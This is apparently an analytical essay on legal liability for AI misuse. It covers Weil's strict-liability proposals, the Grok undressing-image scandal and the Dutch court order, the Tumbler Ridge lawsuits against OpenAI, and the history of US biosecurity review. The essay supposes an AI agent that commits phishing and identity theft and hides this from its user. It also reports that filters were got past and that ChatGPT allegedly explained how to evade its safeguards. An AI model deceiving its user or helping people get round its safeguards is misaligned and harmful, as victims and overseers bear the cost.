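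The clearest example of a rule for agents is Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil says he helped design (*The Case for AI Liability*, 2025). Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent does this by sending phishing emails and stealing people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user wouldn't notice. The bill would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong, and neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the wrong depends on a state of mind, the court could presume that the AI system had the state of mind the court would infer in a person.

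Under this rule, the teacher gets nothing from the developer, because the criminal intended the fraud. If the agent had produced the same emails without a user asking for them, and they had caused the same losses, the developer would be liable. This distinction is reasonable when the user can pay, but looks much less reasonable when the police can't find him.

Weil's criticism of negligence applies better to misuse. He expects courts to ask narrow questions about care. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all. For misuse, the corresponding question is whether the company should have published the weights. That was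 its most important decision in the invented fraud, and courts applying ordinary negligence law might never examine it.

Weil's economic argument also applies to misuse. Customers can leave a company whose product harms them, but third parties can't, so companies spend too little on protecting third parties. Strict liability would make developers pay for that harm and leave them to find the best precautions. Weil adds that strict liability, unlike prescriptive regulation, doesn't require everyone to agree beforehand about how large the risks are.

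One existing route to strict liability is the doctrine of abnormally dangerous (or ultrahazardous) activities. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Weil, considers that doctrine along with negligence and product liability, and discusses voice cloning and coding agents. The doctrine can cover deliberate misuse. In 1978, Alaska's supreme court held companies that stored explosives in a magazine strictly liable after thieves blew it up to hide their thefts.

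Weil's most unusual proposal is for harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for. His example in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) is an AI system that kills a million people. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the company also pays for the uninsurable risk it created. Suppose a model creates $100 million a year in expected uninsurable harm, and such an incident happens on average once every five years. Punitive damages of $500 million per incident would make the company's expected yearly payment equal to the expected harm.

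The proposal in Noema is meant for misaligned systems, such as one that runs a clinical trial and reveals its misalignment before it can do anything worse. A failed attack by a person could be just as revealing, for example if police arrested a man who had used a model to get most of the way to a biological weapon. But there might be no injured person to bring the claim. The proposal also isn't needed for a $30 million fraud, because large companies and insurers can pay damages of that size.

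### The case against Weil

Some lawyers doubt that liability law needs much reform. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

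Kevin Frazier argues against Weil that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that differing state rules would hold back small developers. Weil replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that a strict liability rule contains no requirements to comply with, so less can differ from state to state. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) also disagrees with three writers who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability alone can't solve public good problems. Funding a shared system for detecting scams might be one such problem, since every firm would benefit from the system but none would have enough reason to pay for it.

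Misuse raises objections that matter less for agents. When California's legislature considered SB 1047 in 2024, Meta complained that the bill put too much responsibility on the company that trained the model. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts this objection where a user has changed the model massively, for instance by retraining it. The criminal did retrain the model, but removing refusals takes so little work that this may not count as a massive change.

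A more serious objection is that strict liability can deter the release of open-weight models that do more good than harm. Suppose a free model is worth $20 million to honest users and enables $6 million of additional crime, for a net gain to society of $14 million. Under strict liability, a developer that earns nothing from the model would owe $6 million, so it wouldn't release it. Weil responds to worries about innovation by arguing that companies will still have strong incentives to invest if AI is as useful as he expects. That is convincing for a company that sells access, but much less so for one that gives its weights away. Strict liability for misuse therefore makes most sense for harms so large that the benefits of open release are unlikely to outweigh them.

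The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be lawful. Courts may consider the harm that could have happened, but nobody knows how large an award they would allow for a catastrophe that didn't happen. A proposal published in Lawfare would instead make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible firm can afford. This would give them a reason to watch one another, though careful firms might object to paying for their competitors' mistakes.

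### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could make liability matter to a developer with few assets. Suppose the developer with $10 million in the earlier case must pay for all harm and carry $100 million of cover. If the host screens its users, a premium equal to the expected harm is $600,000 a year without safeguards and $300,000 with them. The developer would therefore spend $200,000 on safeguards to save $300,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't check whether the safeguards work, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer has no reason to add them.

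Insurance can't replace liability, because a company that owes victims nothing has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they create. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance for certain uses.

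Some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. An exclusion in a general liability policy would matter if misuse led to a death or a fire. It would make less difference to the bank fraud, because those policies mostly don't cover purely financial losses.

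Insurers have reasons to be cautious. The journalist Emily Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that AI's opacity and unpredictable failures make it hard to apply the usual legal tests of foreseeability and causation. Misuse could also lead to many claims at once. An insurer can spread the risk of house fires across a country, but thousands of criminals can exploit the same weakness in a popular model in the same week. Even if insurers offered cover, punitive damages would often remain uninsured, because states such as California and New York don't let companies insure against them.

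## Who was held responsible in actual cases of AI misuse?

In early 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. Within three months, a Dutch court used existing law to act against the companies behind Grok. Also in early 2026, a teenager whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but as of 7 December, American courts had not decided whether OpenAI had any duty to warn the police.

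### Grok's image editor

The company xAI develops Grok, and the social network X offers it to its users. Elon Musk controls both companies. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let people have Grok edit any picture on the site, and many used it to undress the people in the pictures.

PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated the number of sexualised Grok images posted on X over 11 days. It examined 20,000 of roughly 4.6 million images, judged 65% of them to be sexualised, and scaled this up to about 3 million. Its estimate that 23,338 images appeared to show minors in a sexualised way is based on only 101 images in the sample. Even if the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok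 is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls these images child sexual abuse material, but the nonprofit counted images that appeared to depict children, and not all of them would necessarily be illegal.

PPC Land's timeline, based largely on the Dutch judgment, shows what happened next:

- 4 January: xAI adds filters against requests for sexualised images of minors.
- 9 January: X restricts image generation to paying users.
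- 14 January: X announces measures to stop its Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing.
- 16 January: *The Guardian* reports that it could still make videos of real women being stripped to bikinis and post them on X.
- 20 January: xAI strengthens its safeguards again.
- 9 March: Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, uses Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person.

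By this account, xAI and X added their main precautions within about three weeks of the launch, which suggests that they could have added at least some of them before it. They also had a warning on 25 December, when, according to the same timeline, Grok produced sexualised images of minors after prompts that got past its filters. The timeline doesn't show whether anyone responsible for the launch knew. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

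X at first publicly blamed the users. In early January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The users did choose to make the images, but the companies had few of the excuses that the developer had in the hypothetical fraud case, because they still controlled the model and much of the misuse happened publicly on their own site.

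### The Dutch court order

Offlimits sued X and xAI on 19 February. It had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

The companies' two defences were hard to reconcile. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI argued at the hearing that it could not stop all abuse and that the court should not penalise it for what malicious users did. But in a letter dated 6 March, three days before Offlimits made its video, the companies' lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok's current image tools allowed people to make such pictures.

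On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X and xAI. According to *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), the court reasoned that the companies must prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts, and that they were contributing to illegal behaviour by failing to put sufficient safeguards in place. This is a judicial answer to the objection about intervening agents, since the user's choice didn't cancel the duty of the companies that supplied the tool and could still control it.

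The court reached this result without needing a law about AI. For the undressing of real people, it relied on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, because a recognisable face is personal data. For child sexual abuse material, it relied on a general rule of Dutch tort law against breaching unwritten standards of social conduct.

PPC Land also reports that the companies admitted they had never tried prompts specifying an underage person, because doing so would itself be prohibited. The court found this inconsistent with their certainty that Grok could not make such images. The court was right, but the companies had a real problem too. A duty to test is badly designed if the test is a crime, so a legislature that wants developers to check for this kind of misuse has to give them a lawful way to do it.

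The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. Grok presumably can't determine from a photograph where someone lives, so the safest way to comply would be to refuse such requests for everyone. The order also bars X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok breaks this rule. Three companies each face a fine of €100,000 for every day of noncompliance, up to €10 million. The combined maximum is less than 3% of X's estimated advertising revenue for 2025, although losing Grok on X might cost the companies more.

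This was a preliminary ruling, so the court did not finally determine who was liable. Offlimits asked for changes to the service, not damages. The companies had to pay €2,226.57 towards Offlimits' legal costs, and the people in the pictures received no compensation.

### What the regulators have decided

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that since March 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. These duties had applied to X for nine months when X launched the image editor.

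The duties in Britain's Online Safety Act did not apply to xAI in the same way as to X. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other through the service. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although it could investigate their spread on X. The Act placed the duty on the host and largely did not cover the developer, even though the same model could make the same picture in both places. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation that covers both companies.

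According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom planned to have its researchers test X and Grok directly in February and March. On 14 October, it narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not found that X broke the law. If it provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

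The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including before launching features that significantly change those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. Her reading is persuasive, but the Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December.

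If Vergnolle is right, the law required X to look for the problem but let X decide where to look. Whoever writes such a requirement should therefore specify which connected products it covers, especially when one owner controls both the product and the platform.

The table compares rules that applied before the images appeared with two that took effect afterwards.

| Rule | Who it binds | In force before the images? | Result by early December 2026 |
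|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and Dutch tort law | X and xAI | Yes | Preliminary order against both |
| EU Digital Services Act | X | Yes | Investigation undecided |
| UK Online Safety Act | X, but largely not standalone Grok | Yes | No finding as of 14 October |
| UK offence of creating such images or requesting their creation | Users | No, since 6 February 2026 | Too late for images made in January |
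| EU ban on AI systems that make such images | Providers and professional users | No, since 2 December 2026 | Only just in force |

Offlimits got its order 35 days after filing, while Ofcom was still collecting evidence after nine months. The comparison is a little unfair to Ofcom, because a preliminary order requires less proof than a final finding and a fine. Still, it suggests that victims' groups need a quick way to enforce an existing duty themselves while harm is continuing.

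### Did Europe need a new ban?

The scandal increased support for the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Euronews (2026) reports that no single EU law had specifically prohibited these tools, and that the EU had mainly treated them as a problem of content, privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs responsible for the bill, said there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". After Parliament approved the bill, he said in its *AI Act* announcement that the tools "impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

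Vergnolle wonders whether Europe should have vigorously enforced its existing laws instead of adding another. The Dutch ruling partly supports her, because it shows that existing law could apply to both companies. But one preliminary decision by one court doesn't settle the law in 27 countries. The ban also directly covers the makers of small undressing apps, which don't count as very large platforms and so have no duty to write risk reports. It is a useful addition for regulating them, and probably less important for X.

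A more specific duty still needs somebody to enforce it. Less than six months before the ban began, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined" (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). It was evidently interested in the hosts as well as the developers.

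In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that plaintiffs in other suits were arguing that the company was responsible for what Grok makes. Both xAI and those plaintiffs could be right, since a user's guilt doesn't show that the company took enough care.

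British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). In the United States, xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, the first such ban in the country. In September, a federal judge left the ban in force while the case continues (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota*).

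### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-detection systems, which look for signs of violence among other things, flagged an account belonging to the suspect in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy but did not refer her to the police. The company confirmed this after the shooting.

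Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting began suing OpenAI in California in the spring, and 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, followed in September. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since become a plaintiff too.

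According to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI argued in September that any legal action belonged in British Columbia. On 7 December, it asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker, while OpenAI accuses them of quoting the attacker's conversations selectively. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

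No court has tested these claims. If the figures are right, they show that ChatGPT's refusals often worked, but not how many harmful requests it answered. They also help the plaintiffs in one respect, because a company that refuses the same person 1,800 times has had many chances to notice her and do more than refuse her requests.

The ban seems to have had a similar weakness, since she apparently found a way to keep using ChatGPT. In its own filing, OpenAI discusses how she reacted to changes in ChatGPT in autumn 2025, months after it had banned the account.

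Much of the Tumbler Ridge case depends on the shooter's ChatGPT logs. *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI wanted to keep the logs sealed, but a judge refused shortly before the company's December motion and allowed only narrow redactions. The ruling makes it easier for outsiders to judge what OpenAI could have known, though it does not decide liability.

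### A duty to warn

OpenAI's usage policy set rules for its customers, and OpenAI enforced them by closing the account. That policy alone gave people in Tumbler Ridge no obvious legal claim. For the plaintiffs to win in negligence, the court must find that OpenAI also owed a duty of care to people who had never used its product.

OpenAI says it doesn't have the duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In California, judges spelled out that duty after a death. In 1969, a patient at a university clinic killed a student, Tatiana Tarasoff, after telling his psychologist what he planned. The psychologist had told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. California's supreme court held in 1976 that therapists must use reasonable care to protect people in her position.

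The plaintiffs' comparison of OpenAI to a therapist has weaknesses. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious. OpenAI has far more users, many of whom write about violence because they are novelists, frightened or bored. But OpenAI did have some warning, because its system for finding dangerous users had identified her.

A general duty to report would also need a threshold. Suppose a company bans 20,000 accounts a year over violence, and two of the account holders later attack someone. If the company reports them all, the police receive 10,000 reports for every attacker. If its staff narrow the list to 500 people and one attacker is among them, the police can investigate more carefully, but they get no warning about the other attacker. A sensible duty would have to define how specific or imminent a threat must be, require trained staff to make the decision,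 and protect the privacy of the many people who meant no harm.

Even a report in June might not have prevented the shooting. The plaintiffs would still have to show what the police could and would have done during the next eight months. OpenAI's decision may turn out to have been a serious mistake, but the later killings don't by themselves prove that the company could have foreseen them in June.

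### Why existing duties worked better for Grok

In the Grok case, existing duties made X and xAI answerable for the images, at least provisionally, though it has not yet been decided whether either company must pay a fine. Legislators then wrote a more specific duty for the future. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a court will have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty before the shooting. If the plaintiffs win, other AI companies will have clearer notice of what courts expect, but OpenAI can fairly complain that nobody had told it about the duty in advance.

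The main reason for the difference is probably that Grok itself produced the unlawful images. Laws on privacy and sexual images already applied to them, so the court only had to connect them to the companies that made and distributed them. OpenAI allegedly kept quiet about a dangerous person, and courts have traditionally been more reluctant to impose liability for failing to act. If the plaintiffs can prove their claim that ChatGPT actively helped her, their case could become more like the Grok case.

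The hypothetical bank fraud would be a harder case than either of these, because the letters would look lawful and the developer would have no logs for a judge to unseal.

### Misuse that nobody hears about

These cases became public partly because the evidence was unusually good. Grok's images appeared on a social network, where researchers could sample them, and OpenAI had kept records of an attacker whom the police quickly identified. The researchers' figure for Grok left out images people made in the separate app and never posted. Misuse of a model that someone runs at home may leave no evidence, so public scandals probably underrepresent open-weight models relative to hosted services.

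These two disasters also don't show whether a duty to refuse, ban or report prevents one attack in ten or nine in ten. OpenAI had a reason to publish its count of refusals once the families sued it, but it would have had much less reason if those refusals had discouraged the user. No one outside OpenAI knows how many of the people it banned in June 2025 then did nothing violent, or how many of those would have been violent without the ban.

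Regulators could ask companies for some of this information, such as how many accounts they ban for violence, how many they refer to the police and how often banned users return. Other successes would still be hard to find. If a company had tested an image editor in 2025, found that it undressed people in photos and shelved it, the company would have done what the law is meant to encourage, but there would have been no pictures to count.

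## Where did advance duties fail in biosecurity?

Biologists have had duties to prevent the misuse of their work for much longer than AI developers have, so they have a longer record to judge. In the United States, officials usually wrote the rules after a scare. For most of the past 20 years, the rules covered only a short list of pathogens, and they still mainly bind people who receive government funding. The rules also relied on scientists to report their own projects, and scientists reported very few.

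The rules concern legitimate research that could also help someone spread disease. Officials call the most worrying of this research "dual-use research of concern". Some of the cases below raised fears of laboratory accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and the same rules often covered both.

### Who was supposed to catch what

The American system grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Academies report known as the Fink report after its committee chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and an Australian experiment published that year, in which scientists working on pest control unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

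The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that should undergo security review before they begin, such as work that would make a pathogen spread more easily. It proposed that existing laboratory safety committees do the reviews. It also led to a federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Five parties have since shared the work.

| Party | Main duty | When it acts |
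|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Notice that a project could be misused, and say so | Before and during the work |
| University or company | Review flagged projects and plan how to reduce the risk | Before and during the work |
| Funder | Decide whether to pay, and on what conditions | Before the work and at each renewal |
| Advisory board | Advise the government, sometimes on a particular paper | When someone asks |
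| Journal | Decide whether to publish, and in how much detail | After the work |

Douglas examined this division of moral labour. Its weakness is that the other four mostly see what the researcher shows them, so all four may miss a project that the researcher doesn't flag.

### Rules written after a scare

The advisory board proposed a full system of review in 2007. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, when a dispute over bird flu research forced officials to address the matter.

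In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded and identify projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven dangerous effects. A 2014 policy extended the duty to universities. A scientist who used a listed pathogen or toxin had to tell a university committee, which decided whether the project was of concern.

Later in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government also stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted this pause in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new procedure. An agency that wanted to fund a proposal now had to send it to a panel at the department if the agency itself judged the work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

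A policy issued in 2024 combined the two systems and covered many more pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to replace it and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. In June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would end support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest, according to a University of Maine summary.

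The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens. It bans federal funding for any research that could seriously harm society and that either seeks one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. A project that only might produce such an outcome needs a recommendation from a single new review body.

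The new duties are much more detailed than the old ones. Before applying for funding, researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either group. They must keep reassessing it, and if it may now fall into one, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. Universities must have a review committee of at least five experts and an official who certifies each application under penalty of law. Journals have no firm duty, though their editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly.

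Nobody yet knows how well this works. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. NIH had helped fund both projects. Scientists had reviewed the grant applications and safety committees had looked at containment, but no federal rule required anyone to ask beforehand whether the results would be safe to publish.

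That question came up only after the papers had reached *Nature* and *Science*, whose editors asked the advisory board for a security review. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) points out that scientists had no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project at that stage.

The board first recommended that the journals leave out certain details. In March 2012 it met again and, citing new information about the risks and benefits, supported publishing revised versions of both papers, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that the real aim had been "to get us out of this difficult situation".

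The board was in that situation because it became involved so late. The results already existed, other scientists had heard about them, and nobody had a system for sharing the missing details only with people who needed them. A reviewer who had seen the plans before the experiments began could have asked for a safer design or advised NIH not to fund the work.

In response, NIH published seven criteria in early 2013 for funding similar H5N1 work, including that no safer method could answer the same question. The criteria rightly moved the decision to before the research began. But they did not cover who would be responsible, or who would pay compensation, if such a virus escaped. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson raised that question in *Nature* soon afterwards.

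### A virus that wasn't on the list

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper describing how a University of Alberta team, led by the virologist David Evans, had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The team hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Horsepox isn't considered a threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Critics worried that the paper would make it easier for someone to bring smallpox back.

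The American rules didn't apply because the team worked in Canada and a private company, Tonix, had paid for the research. Horsepox was also missing from the rules' list of 15 agents, so even a federally funded team in the United States might not have had to report the project.

The work did get some scrutiny. Canada regulated the safe handling of pathogens, and a World Health Organization committee on smallpox heard about the project in late 2016, after the team had made the virus. *PLOS ONE* then put the paper before its own dual-use committee, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. But nobody seems to have had the job of deciding beforehand whether a possible vaccine justified showing that the virus could be made. By the time the journal's committee met, rejecting the paper would have hidden only the method, because it was already known that the method worked.

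### A grant that NIH didn't refer

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied animal viruses, received NIH grants and passed some of the money to other laboratories, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In January 2023, the health department's inspector general published an audit of three of EcoHealth's grants, totaling about $8 million.

NIH staff had recognised that some of EcoHealth's research might be risky, but they concluded that it wasn't likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, so they didn't send it to the department's panel. As a precaution, they made EcoHealth promise to report certain unexpected results immediately. The panel reviewed only what the agencies sent, so it had no chance to disagree with NIH.

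NIH then enforced its own conditions poorly. A progress report due in September 2019 didn't arrive until August 2021, and the auditors faulted NIH for not following up sooner. NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to report a result promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this. The auditors also found that EcoHealth could not get records it needed from the Wuhan institute.

The audit did not try to establish where Covid-19 came from, and the fear in this case was of an accident more than of misuse. The case is still a useful test of how the duties fitted together. Researcher, grantee, funder and panel each had a role, but the agency that had already chosen to fund the work also decided whether to seek an outside opinion. In January 2025, more than five years after the missed report, the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

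### Review that flagged almost nothing

These cases became famous partly because reviewers rarely objected to anything else. According to Rappert, only 3 of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals received an extra security review. The publisher of *Nature* identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. From 2009 to early 2014, the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged two applications and turned both down on scientific grounds.

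NIH's own reviews look similar. In *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) report that fewer than 800 of NIH's more than 50,000 projects involved an agent covered by the 2012 policy, and that NIH classed 10 as research of concern. They welcome this because it suggests that a funder can oversee the dangerous work without burdening everyone else.

Rappert is more suspicious and asks whether the reviewers were able to recognise a problem. We cannot tell from the numbers, because nobody systematically rechecked the papers and projects that had passed. The 28 submissions flagged at *Nature*'s publisher could have been all of the problematic ones or only a tenth of them.

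Several of Rappert's reasons for suspicion are convincing. Reviewers looked at one paper or proposal at a time, and a single paper rarely adds much to what scientists already know. The team that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 completed a long series of funded and published studies, and somebody could have questioned any of them. Developers of open-weight models can make the same mistake by comparing each release only with the one before.

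The reviewers also had no good way to estimate the risk, because they would have had to guess whether some unknown person would use a result, for what, and how soon. Most people took the benefits of research for granted and asked anyone who objected for proof of harm. The process also depended on scientists to raise the alarm, although studies found that few of them knew much about misuse.

Some evidence suggests that scientists were more careful than the formal reviews indicate. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of the people surveyed completed it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

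### Why not leave it to the profession?

Scientists generally prefer to regulate themselves. In 2014, the German Ethics Council recommended a law and a national commission that researchers would have to consult, but the national science academy and the main research funder favoured self-regulation. They later suggested that existing research-ethics committees could take on the task.

In *The dual use of research ethics committees*, Salloch (2018) argues that professional codes and ethics committees aren't enough to prevent misuse. A profession can discipline its own members under its ethical code, but the person who misuses a discovery will often be an outsider. Ethics committees include doctors, lawyers and ethicists, who know little about terrorism and may not be allowed to see secret intelligence. Their members also have a professional interest in letting research go ahead.

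Salloch would use self-regulation for training and advice, and law for the most dangerous work. She argues from how the committees are set up, because there was only anecdotal evidence of how they had handled real projects. But the three incidents above support her point about the conflict of interest. In the EcoHealth case, the party judging the project had a stake in it although it was not part of the research team.

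American ethics boards are an even worse fit. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. This limit is defensible. The boards exist to protect participants, and a board that could consider every later effect might block research because it disliked the political implications.

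An ethics board can therefore approve a study that is safe for its participants but whose findings would help a terrorist. The board would not have made a mistake, because assessing the risk of misuse was never its job. Many experiments on pathogens have no human participants and don't go to an ethics board. The bioethicist David Resnik, whom Salloch cites, thinks that separate committees should review dual-use research. That seems better than giving ethics boards a second job that conflicts with their instructions.

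### The companies that make DNA

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA are well placed to prevent misuse because synthesis is the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). They can check an order against the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. They can also check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

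The US health department published guidance on screening orders and customers in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. No supplier has to follow it, though many do. Some of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen every order and customer. They pay for the screening themselves, including the staff who investigate false alarms, while the public benefits. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster.

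Voluntary screening tends to fail where it matters most, because even if nine out of ten suppliers screen perfectly, the tenth can still sell to a customer the others refused. When researchers tested suppliers in 2024, most filled orders that proper screening should have stopped.

In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared that they screened. This would have been a clever way to use government money to put pressure on suppliers, although it relied on them to vouch for themselves. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The July 2026 policy binds researchers, institutions and funding agencies, but not suppliers.

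Legislators have tried to make screening compulsory. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in Congress in 2023, would have required the health department to regulate suppliers. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would give the Commerce Department a similar task. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would create binding duties for suppliers of certain biological products.

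A binding rule would also help when nobody takes responsibility because a supplier assumes that the university has reviewed its customer's project, while the university assumes that the supplier screens orders. But Chan and colleagues warn that screening has relied largely on similarity to known dangerous sequences, so a supplier could obey the law and still miss a new one.

### Five causes of failure

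The failures had different causes, and removing one cause can leave the others in place. The table lists each cause with its clearest example and the change in the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy.

| Cause | Clearest example | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
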